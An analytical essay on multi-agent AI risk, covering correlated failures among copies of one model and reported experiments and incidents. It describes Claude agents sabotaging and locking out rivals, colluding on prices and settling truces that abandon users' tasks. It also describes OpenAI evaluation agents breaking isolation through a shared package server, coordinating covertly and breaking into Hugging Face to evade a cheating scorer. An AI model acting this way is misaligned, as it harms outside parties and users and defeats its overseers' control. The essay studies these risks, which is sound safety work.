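# Many copies of one AI model and agents from different developers as sources of interaction risk

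## Copies of one model, agents from rival developers, and who can test them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step, acts (edits a file, sends a message, places an order), observes the result and continues. Companies already run many agents at once, and agents from different companies have begun to work in the same codebases and markets. A group of agents can do harm that no member would do alone. For example, one agent's false figure can end up in ten other agents' reports, or thousands of shopping agents can leave a supplier in the same minute. Researchers call these multi-agent risks.

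When every agent in a group is a copy of one company's model, the worry is that all the copies will make the same mistake. When the agents run on models from competing companies, the worry is that nobody has seen the combination before. It is plausible that a company could have tested its own copies in advance and that nobody could have tested the combination, but neither claim is obviously right.

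### Two kinds of group

The developer is the company that trains a model. The operator is the company or person that deploys an agent and sets its task, prompt and tools, and is often not the developer. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and standing instructions. Each running agent is an instance, or copy, and instances of one model differ only in their prompt, tools and history. Interacting agents form a same-model group if they all run on one model, and a mixed group if they run on models from two or more developers.

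Developers have an economic reason to run many copies of one model. Software agents are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

The copies behave alike because they share weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model continues a text. Given the same text, two copies assign practically the same probabilities to every possible next word. The software then draws a word at random, so the outputs vary, but they reflect the same tendencies. If the model misreads a certain date format, every copy is prone to misread it. Different prompts can make copies behave differently, but an operator that starts 200 agents for one job has little reason to write 200 prompts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026),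 a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, says that one flaw in a single specification repeats across the whole population of such agents, unlike in a workforce of independently minded employees. The randomness of the draw does not help much either. The experiments in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used it to make agents' outputs more diverse, and the risks remained.

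### Common cause, spread and emergent dynamics

Agents can go wrong together in several ways, which a classroom can illustrate. Their errors can have a common cause, as when a textbook has a misprint and thirty pupils who never spoke to one another write down the same wrong answer. An error can also spread, as when one pupil gets a sum wrong, the neighbour copies it, and the mistake travels along the row. In an emergent dynamic, the problem arises from how the agents respond to one another, as when each pupil talks a little louder to be heard over the others until the whole room is shouting, although any of them alone would talk at a normal volume.

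Agents may share a flaw in their weights or in anything else that several of them rely on. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted retrieval indices (the databases in which agents look up documents), shared telemetry and common tool backends as examples. One such fault can mislead even very different models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds prompt templates and overlapping training data. Agents running on different models can therefore also fail from a common cause, though identical weights are about as thorough a common cause as possible.

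Hammond and colleagues showed in a small experiment how errors spread. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and after each rewrite it tried to answer the questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. These are old models, and the percentages would surely differ today, but errors can build up in any chain of imperfect copies.

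Mistakes can also spread among agents from different developers. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list and created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share no weights, so the mistake spread through the chat and the file system.

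In their hypothetical example of an emergent dynamic, many consumers have agents that look for the cheapest insurance. One insurer lowers its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it. The insurer responds to the surge in demand by raising its price, the agents switch to another company, and the cycle repeats. Testing one of these agents alone would not reveal the cycle, because each agent's choices are sensible on their own.

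I have kept the mechanisms apart because they call for different tests.

A developer can find a common cause with a single copy if it tries the input that triggers the fault. It needs at least two agents in contact to observe spread. An emergent dynamic may appear only in the full group, after the agents have had time to react to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of agents within a single organisation, likewise lists "monoculture collapse", in which similar models share a weakness to the same inputs, separately from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors. Real failures can combine the two. A common cause makes spread easier because an agent that shares its neighbour's blind spots is less able to correct the neighbour's mistakes.

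### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose that N agents attempt a task and each fails with probability p. Write ρ (rho) for the correlation between the failures of any two of them: 0 if one agent's failure gives no hint about another's, 1 if they all fail together or not at all. On average a share p of the agents fails, whatever ρ is. The variance of that share, which measures how far it swings around its average, is

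p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, one agent's outcome has variance p(1 − p), and any two outcomes have covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of agents that fail, p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. As the group grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ does not change, so beyond a certain size adding agents barely reduces the variance.

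If 1,000 agents each fail with probability p = 1%, the expected number of failures is ten, with or without correlation. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3 agents, and most runs have between 4 and 16 failures. If ρ = 0.2, the variance of the share that fails is 0.0099 × 0.2008, or about 0.002, so the standard deviation is about 45 agents. Since a run cannot have fewer than zero failures, a standard deviation of 45 around an average of ten must come from rare runs with very many failures.

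One simple mechanism that gives exactly this correlation is for the agents to all fail or all succeed together with probability 20%, and otherwise to fail independently. Then about four runs in five have around ten failures, nearly all the rest have none, and in one run out of 500 all thousand agents fail at once. Other mechanisms with the same ρ would produce smaller disasters more often, because the formula determines only how much the number of failures varies between runs.

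When ρ = 0.2, testing 1,000 copies under one set of conditions estimates p no better than testing five independent agents would. The developer therefore needs to test under more conditions rather than with more copies. Under the simple mechanism, it would need hundreds of different conditions to have a fair chance of seeing the mass failure even once.

Correlated errors also make it less useful for one agent to review another's work. If each errs 1% of the time independently, both err together once in 10,000 tasks. With ρ = 0.2, it happens about once in 480. The value 0.2 is only illustrative and may be too low for copies of one model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at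 least one failed, a correlation of 0.916. This is far from independence, but the second agent works from the first one's output, which may account for part of the correlation, and results from one small model on one family of tasks can't be generalized to all models and tasks.

In a mixed group, ρ becomes an average over all pairs of agents. If the thousand agents are divided evenly among four developers, ρ stays at 0.2 within each developer's share, and different developers' models fail independently, the standard deviation drops from 45 to about 22. The independence assumption is doubtful, since models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to the literature reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

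### Same developer, same operator

A group of agents can have one operator or several, whether the agents are copies of one model or come from different developers. All four combinations occur or could easily occur.

| | One developer's model | Models from several developers |
|---|---|---|
| **One operator** | A coding agent starts copies of itself to work on parts of a job | A firm has one developer's model write code and another developer's model review it |
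| **Several operators** | Rival shops on one marketplace set prices with agents that all run on one model | Contributors to an open-source project edit the same code, some with Anthropic's Claude Code and others with OpenAI's Codex |

The rival shops are a hard case for relying on developers to test their own copies. The developer has the weights of every pricing agent, but it did not write the shops' prompts and may not know that these customers compete with one another. Each shop knows its own prompt but not which model its rivals use. Their agents form a same-model group even though nobody set out to build one.

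The firm that uses a writer and a reviewer from different developers is in the reverse position. Unlike either developer, the firm sees the two agents work together, and it can test both in a closed environment before using them on a real product. The AI Village falls in the same category because one operator runs models from several developers.

### Existing ways to sort the risks

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are after. Agents that have the same goal and still fail to cooperate are a case of miscoordination. If their goals differ and they fail to cooperate, the result is conflict. Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it, as between competing sellers. To these failure modes they add seven risk factors, which are largely independent of the agents' precise incentives:

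- information asymmetries, when private information leads to deception or misunderstanding;
- network effects, when small changes in the agents or their connections transform the behaviour of the whole;
- selection pressures, when training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, when agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
- problems of commitment and trust, which can block deals that would benefit everyone;
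- emergent agency, when harmless parts combine into a whole with new goals or capabilities;
- multi-agent security, the new kinds of attack that groups of agents make possible.

Who trained the models matters to this scheme in only one passage, the discussion of homogeneity and correlated failures under network effects. Hammond and colleagues argue there that only well-resourced companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so there are few of them, and if that continues, many of the world's agents will run on a handful of similar models. Every agent built on a model would then share its weaknesses, biases and security holes. They expect overlapping training data and the practice of training models on other models' output to worsen the problem by making rival developers' models more alike, which would blur the distinction between a same-model group and a mixed one. Their premise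 about cost is open to challenge, and they themselves note that newcomers had recently built highly capable models for less. Their remedies include using a greater variety of models, monitoring for correlated behaviour, and releasing model updates gradually so that a new flaw does not reach every copy at once.

Reid and colleagues, in the 2026 report, instead divide deployments by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents must both follow. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose controls on the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework, such as a marketplace's terms of participation. Open environments have no central authority, so it is sensible to distrust unknown agents by default. An organisation can also move out of singular governance without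 noticing, for example when a customer sends an agent to use a service built for humans, because the organisation does not govern that agent.

These tiers depend on who operates the agents, not on who developed them. Where an AI vendor runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the deploying organisation as jointly deploying one agent. A company whose agents come from three developers is therefore still under singular governance, while two shops that use the same model on one marketplace are under federated governance. Knowledge of shared models differs by tier. A single organisation chooses whether its agents share a model. Between organisations under a common framework, sharing is incidental, and participants cannot observe it unless the framework requires disclosure. In open environments, nobody can verify whether agents share a model.

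### Two claims about testing

The claim about copies is that their developer could test them before they do any harm. In its favour, the developer has the weights, can start as many instances as it is willing to pay for, and can change the model if it dislikes the results. But it has to guess the prompts, tools and tasks that operators will supply, and it has to test the copies as a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Reid and colleagues add that group tests can become prohibitively expensive, that repeated runs from the same starting point can end differently, and that existing methods therefore rely on simplified simulations that differ widely from deployment. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the company's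 red team writes that it has begun to study interactions between agents but remains very uncertain about what they look like at scale. The claim that a developer "could test" copies may therefore mean that a test was possible in principle, that the developer could have afforded it, or that it would have caught the problem.

The claim about mixed groups is that no developer can simulate or control them. Reid and colleagues describe a "joint evaluation gap" between organisations, in which no participant can inspect the others' agents or load them into its own test environment. A participant can build stand-ins, perhaps from further instances of its own agent, but the test is then only as good as its guesses about the real agents. Joint tests would be better, if rivals can agree to hold them. The claim applies only to developers, since an operator that runs a mixed group by itself can test the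 same agents it will deploy.

An operator may be able to control agents even when it cannot simulate how they will interact. The AI Village's operator did not foresee the contact list incident, but it could remove an agent, and it eventually banned o3 after months of fabricated information. A marketplace can suspend a seller's agent even if it cannot predict what a hundred sellers' agents will do together. A failure among copies that no practical test would have revealed is evidence against the claim about copies. The claim about mixtures is weakened if someone tested a mixed group in advance or brought it under control in time.

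## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

In a study published on 13 August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team put groups of up to 80 Claude agents into shared environments and recorded what they did. Claude comes in several lines, including Sonnet, Opus and the more capable Mythos, and within a line a higher number means a newer model. When Anthropic compared models, each group consisted of copies of a single model. Anthropic also wrote the prompts and ran the machines, so it was both developer and operator and had none of the blind spots that come from splitting those roles.

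### Hunting for bugs and building games

In the first experiment, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. All the agents received the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, the team ran agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

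With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for the independent agents. The group also generated about four times as much text, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities it found were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods cost about the same per vulnerability. A group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities.

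The 45 copies had identical weights and prompts, but they built their own tools and came to specialise in different types of vulnerability. Reading different code and forum posts was probably enough to make them diverge, which means that copies are most alike at the start of a job.

An agent that misses a bug doesn't hinder the other agents' search, but building a large program is harder to divide up because its parts depend on each other. The team had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy browser game. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposal to merge its work into the main version. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

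Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their pull requests merged, mainly because each agent kept to files it wrote itself. Only Sonnet 5 both had a high merge rate and did real work on shared files, but the games it built were bad, as were those built by the other models.

The share of work that was merged fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for the two older models. A developer that had tested only ten copies would have underestimated the problems that occurred with 80.

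Anthropic tried assigning roles to the agents, and also tried naming one of them CEO and telling the rest to take assignments from it, but neither made much difference. A commentary on the study, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), suggests that the CEO had little effect because it had no power to cancel work or manage a budget. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not test a CEO with those powers.

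### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning they often act the same way in situations where different people would act differently. Copies in the same situation share the same tendencies, so if one option is much more likely than the rest, most copies choose it.

The clearest case comes from an early version of the game experiment. Thirty agents came online at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". They had the same instructions and no history yet, so almost nothing distinguished them. Branch names are meant to keep different people's work separate, which fails if most of the team chooses the same one.

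In a writers' workshop, the agents wrote short fiction and criticised one another's stories. They had no guidance on subject matter, but several agents in several runs called their first submission "The Cartographer's Last Commission". An agent might have borrowed the title from another in the same run, but agents in separate runs had no contact, so the repetition across runs must have a common cause.

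The team also asked a group of agents to work together while each made something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code into a runnable program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. The similar choices reflect shared taste, but the repeated failures are more worrying because they suggest that a copy that gets stuck can't count on another copy to know the solution.

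The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting always gives the individual a higher reward, but everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all defect. If the game is repeated, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors in later rounds. Anthropic's agents could communicate as they played. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which severely reduced their overall rewards. In a more varied group, some players would probably have kept cooperating or defected at a different time. If the model had favoured steady cooperation, the same uniformity would have helped the group.

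In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. A single agent doing this would gain an advantage and do limited damage, but because every copy found the same trick, none gained much and the queue became nearly useless.

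However, the queue is weaker evidence about sameness than the branch names are. Any agent has a reason to ask more often if that gets its jobs through, so a mixed group might have flooded the system too. Low variance among the agents meant that none of them held back.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends that the system itself enforce request quotas and waiting times. That seems safer, because the owner of a queue can impose a quota without knowing which models its users run or how those models will react to one another.

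A shared task can also lead agents to converge on the same problem. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 copies of Opus 4.6 to work on one codebase with minimal supervision. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents moved on to a single giant task, compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to Anthropic's engineering blog, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Agents from 16 different developers might well have done the same, since the bug blocked them all.

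### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all sellers have the same costs, theory predicts that they will undercut one another until the price is close to cost. The Claude sellers all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

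With a private channel, the agents began to collude in the first round, when one of them pointed out that a price war would destroy everyone's margin. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the team removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

Anthropic counts the second result as collusion too. If the prices were well above cost, it was tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. But sellers that compete prices down to cost also end up with equal prices. Telling the two apart requires the price level or the profits, and Anthropic gives neither for this version of the game.

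It is also unclear how much the sellers' sameness mattered. Anthropic argues that competition can disappear when agents all act alike. A price agreement collapses if one member undercuts the rest, and a group of copies is less likely to contain a member that does. But undercutting is equivalent to defecting, and in the prisoner's dilemma all the copies defected. Copies are likely to act alike, but their sameness doesn't determine whether they will cooperate. The instruction to maximise profit may be enough to explain the collusion. To find out, one would have to compare these groups with groups of sellers from several developers, as other researchers have done.

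Some evidence suggests that a developer can remove such behaviour by changing how it trains a model. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. It left that training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

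### Judging what other agents report

Mistakes spread more easily if agents believe whatever they hear. Anthropic tested how well an agent copes with false reports by giving one listener agent ten to fifteen decisions to make, such as which of two routes to take. The listener relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripted programs. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the routing task fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

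A second test had groups of four agents choose between two options, for example two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual members held other facts that should have been enough to show that the other option was better. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

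So a developer that tested one copy at a time would have seen nearly perfect scores. This supports the warning that results for individual agents may not carry over to groups. It is little evidence that the failure comes from the agents being copies of one model, because human groups fail at such tasks in the same way. They discuss what everybody already knows, and members don't press the facts that only they have.

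Anthropic notes that simply making the agents more or less trusting would not fix both problems. More scepticism would protect the listener from the lying scout, but it would also make a group quicker to dismiss the one member who knows better.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic ran one experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real deployments, though it does not describe the original case. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the backend was on a fourth, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. The team ran 120 episodes per model and observed each episode for four hours.

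The agents quickly assumed that someone was deliberately getting in their way, whichever model they ran on. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They locked rivals out of the machine, automatically shut down rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as something harmless or as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if an agent settled the matter by locking the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group was episodes that were never settled.

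Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, with dozens left unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace, and Anthropic counted these episodes as truces. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can resort to force more quickly.

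Some truces went well. The agents apologised in messages attached to their code, removed what they had planted, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several episodes, however, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to compare the application's performance in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. In one of them, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win, and its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents conceded and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

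*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for through a deal they had no part in. At least two had to be disappointed, since one backend cannot be fully migrated to three languages. The problem is that the agents chose which two without asking anyone.

### Sameness and conflicting instructions

These agents fought despite having identical weights. Their goals came from their instructions, and different target languages were enough to make those goals incompatible. Three agents from three developers would have faced the same conflict if given the same three tasks.

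Copies of the same model handled the conflict in similar ways. All the models started with the same kind of instructions and the same access to the machines, but Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and the two oldest models usually did not. So although the instructions caused the conflict, how it ended depended in large part on the model.

Being copies of one model may even have helped the Mythos 5 agents reach truces, because a truce requires everyone's consent and a single stubborn agent in a mixed group could block it. If each agent is willing to settle with probability q, independently of the others, a group of three reaches a truce with probability q³, so a truce rate of 98% implies that q is about 99.3%. Replacing one of the three with an agent that is willing only half the time lowers the rate to about 49%. This is only a rough illustration, because real agents can persuade or provoke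 one another.

Anthropic could test this without another developer's help by putting Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 in the same episode. It could also give all three copies the same target language, to see whether they would still sabotage one another when they had no reason to. The published results include neither variation.

### From these experiments to real deployments

Some of the most striking figures, including the 2.4 million requests and the 18 identical branch names, come from a single run. They show that such things can happen but not how often. The evidence on the turf war and the group decisions is much stronger, with 120 and 400 episodes per model respectively, but those rates are for situations that researchers built. In the turf war, the researchers gave the agents contradictory tasks and gave each one full administrative control of the shared machine. *The Agents Called a Truce.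 Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, and notes that Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code that would let others repeat the work.

Because no group included another developer's model, the study can't show that copies behave more alike than a mixed group would in the same environment. Anthropic also didn't run the branch-name or fiction experiments with people, so its statement that humans would vary more is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

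Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than the ones in these experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and so different contexts, and presumably won't all be Claude. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. How much agents vary will depend on the deployment. Shopping agents that have served different people for months will have little history in common, but an operator that starts hundreds of copies with one prompt comes close to recreating the experimental conditions.

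The study shows that a developer can find serious problems by testing groups of copies of its own model. It is less clear that Anthropic found them in advance, because the turf war experiment followed behaviour that had already occurred in deployment, and vetted partners had had access to Mythos 5 for two months when the results came out.

Tests of this kind are also rare in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. The Cooperative AI Foundation found only Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capability in the card for Claude Opus 5. It seems to have missed the section on multi-agent tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though that section is in the chapter on capabilities rather than the one on alignment. Agents may also act as a group when a test doesn't call for it. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging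 Face in July 2026 coordinated during an evaluation in which they should have worked independently.

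## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could hack. It intended each agent to work alone. Over the next six days, without instructions from anyone at OpenAI, about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part, also without instructions, in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

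Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and OpenAI let them spend six days on its premises as embedded evaluators. They had access to the contents of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

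### How an evaluation became an attack

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to turn that vulnerability into a working attack. To prove the attack works, the agent retrieves a hidden piece of data. The instructions prohibited getting the data any other way. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. Every agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. But all the sandboxes fetched software packages from the same internal server.

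Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents on the package server. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon moved from asking for help to joint projects, in which dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks looked for a way to cheat that would work for all of them.

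The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public web. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, the agents had run their own commands on 41 of the production systems that process users' datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

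### What the agents had in common

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Nearly all the agents were therefore copies of one model, and all of them came from one developer. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Agents had begun leaving notes on the package server well before the evaluation. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file wrote a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. OpenAI also trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, though it says it enables this only for a fraction of samples and otherwise intends its agents to stay isolated. It believes the models learned from the tool that collaboration is useful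 and generalised this to any channel they could find. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but that the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

If OpenAI is right, its training was a common cause, because every copy already had the tendency before it met another agent. The timing offers some support for this. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the package server with a fresh one, which wiped all the old messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were using the new server to communicate. They can't have learned this from the old messages, so the idea must have come from their training or their situation.

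ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve by the intended route. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. This share may be lower than the estimate because models solved some tasks by other routes. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

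This helps explain why most copies did not take part. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, then at most 6% joined the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. Agents with the same weights usually took part only if they also had a hopeless task, plenty of time and a server on which they could encounter each other.

### What passed from agent to agent

The agent that opened the board later handed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newer agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. The recipients often delegated parts of the work to others. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

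Agents also followed each other's example. One noted that the attack was outside its scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In rare cases, they restrained each other instead. One asked the board for permission to email a real researcher about access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. No agent tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

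The message board also gives an unusually clear example of the difference between a common cause and spread. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody ever wrote to it. Five hours later, a second agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first. Both were probably responding to the same problem, an overcrowded board, in the way that their model tends to respond. The next day, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox, decided to adopt the convention and made its own. The three mailboxes alone would not show which agents had invented the idea and which had copied it, but Wijk and colleagues could tell because they had the agents' reasoning.

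Agents could influence others through what they left behind, even after they had stopped running. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found code and key material from the earlier activity on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a different internal OpenAI model with different post-training (the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour), so spread did not require identical weights, as in the AI Village.

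Shared weights may have made it easier, though. Wijk and colleagues were surprised that agents immediately understood messages that seemed far too terse to make sense on their own. They suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already share much of the context a stranger would need to understand them.

The group did some things that no single agent could have done. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. "Recruiters" looked for such volunteers and sometimes pressured them. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, whereas the copies of Claude in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma all defected.

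### Which causes mattered most

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server and another reproduced it. This looks like contagion, but it could also have had a common cause. All these agents wanted information about the scorer, and they all learned at the same time that a promising source had become available. Each might have joined even without knowing that any other agent had.

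Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Of these agents, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned task solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Taken at face value, these reasons suggest that the shared goal mattered much more than peer influence.

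However, agents may not report peer influence even when it is strong. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes an experiment at the security company Check Point in which one agent worked on a finance team with ten teammates. The agent needed a file from a folder that its instructions forbade it to open, so the correct response was to report the problem and ask for help. Only this agent ran on a model. The researchers scripted its teammates' messages, which let them change one thing between conditions and repeat each condition hundreds of times.

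When teammates argued for breaking the rule, the agent broke it in 9–17% of runs, depending on the argument, compared with 33% without any argument. The agent broke the rule more often when teammates first promised to obey it and then reported that they had opened the folder. In the main series, it did so in 44% of runs when no teammate reversed this way, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did. In more than 400 violations after such reversals, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason.

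The teammates were scripts, so the agent was not responding to any similarity between its weights and theirs. Agents from rival developers could presumably influence one another the same way. The experiment has limits. It used one unnamed model, the researchers had tuned the scenario so that the agent would start out undecided, and Check Point sells a product to prevent such violations. It still casts doubt on inferring that peers mattered little in the Hugging Face attack from the fact that few agents mentioned them.

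Other gaps make it impossible to say how much each cause contributed. OpenAI withheld details of how many agents it launched, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the research model was more likely to join than GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents with impossible tasks are hard to compare with the rest because they had more reason to look for the board. There was also no control group with the same tasks and model but no board. OpenAI could run that comparison in a secure environment and add another in which an agent with a solvable task reads the same messages.

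The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that it once failed to say that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They could not rule out that it had misled them. A reviewer from another developer would have been a useful check.

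### Misalignment that depends on the situation

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that the incident points to the danger of a model that behaves well in most situations but badly in a particular one, such as a long and hopeless task. If many copies are in that situation, they may all start behaving badly at about the same time, even though none of them had been waiting for a signal. This differs from the danger many people worry about most, which is a model that secretly has the same bad goal wherever it runs.

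The Foundation allows for both spread and a common cause, such as a harmful feature of a codebase that thousands of copies work on. It concludes that today's models can't be called safe based only on evidence that they lack consistent hidden goals. It also recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different model family.

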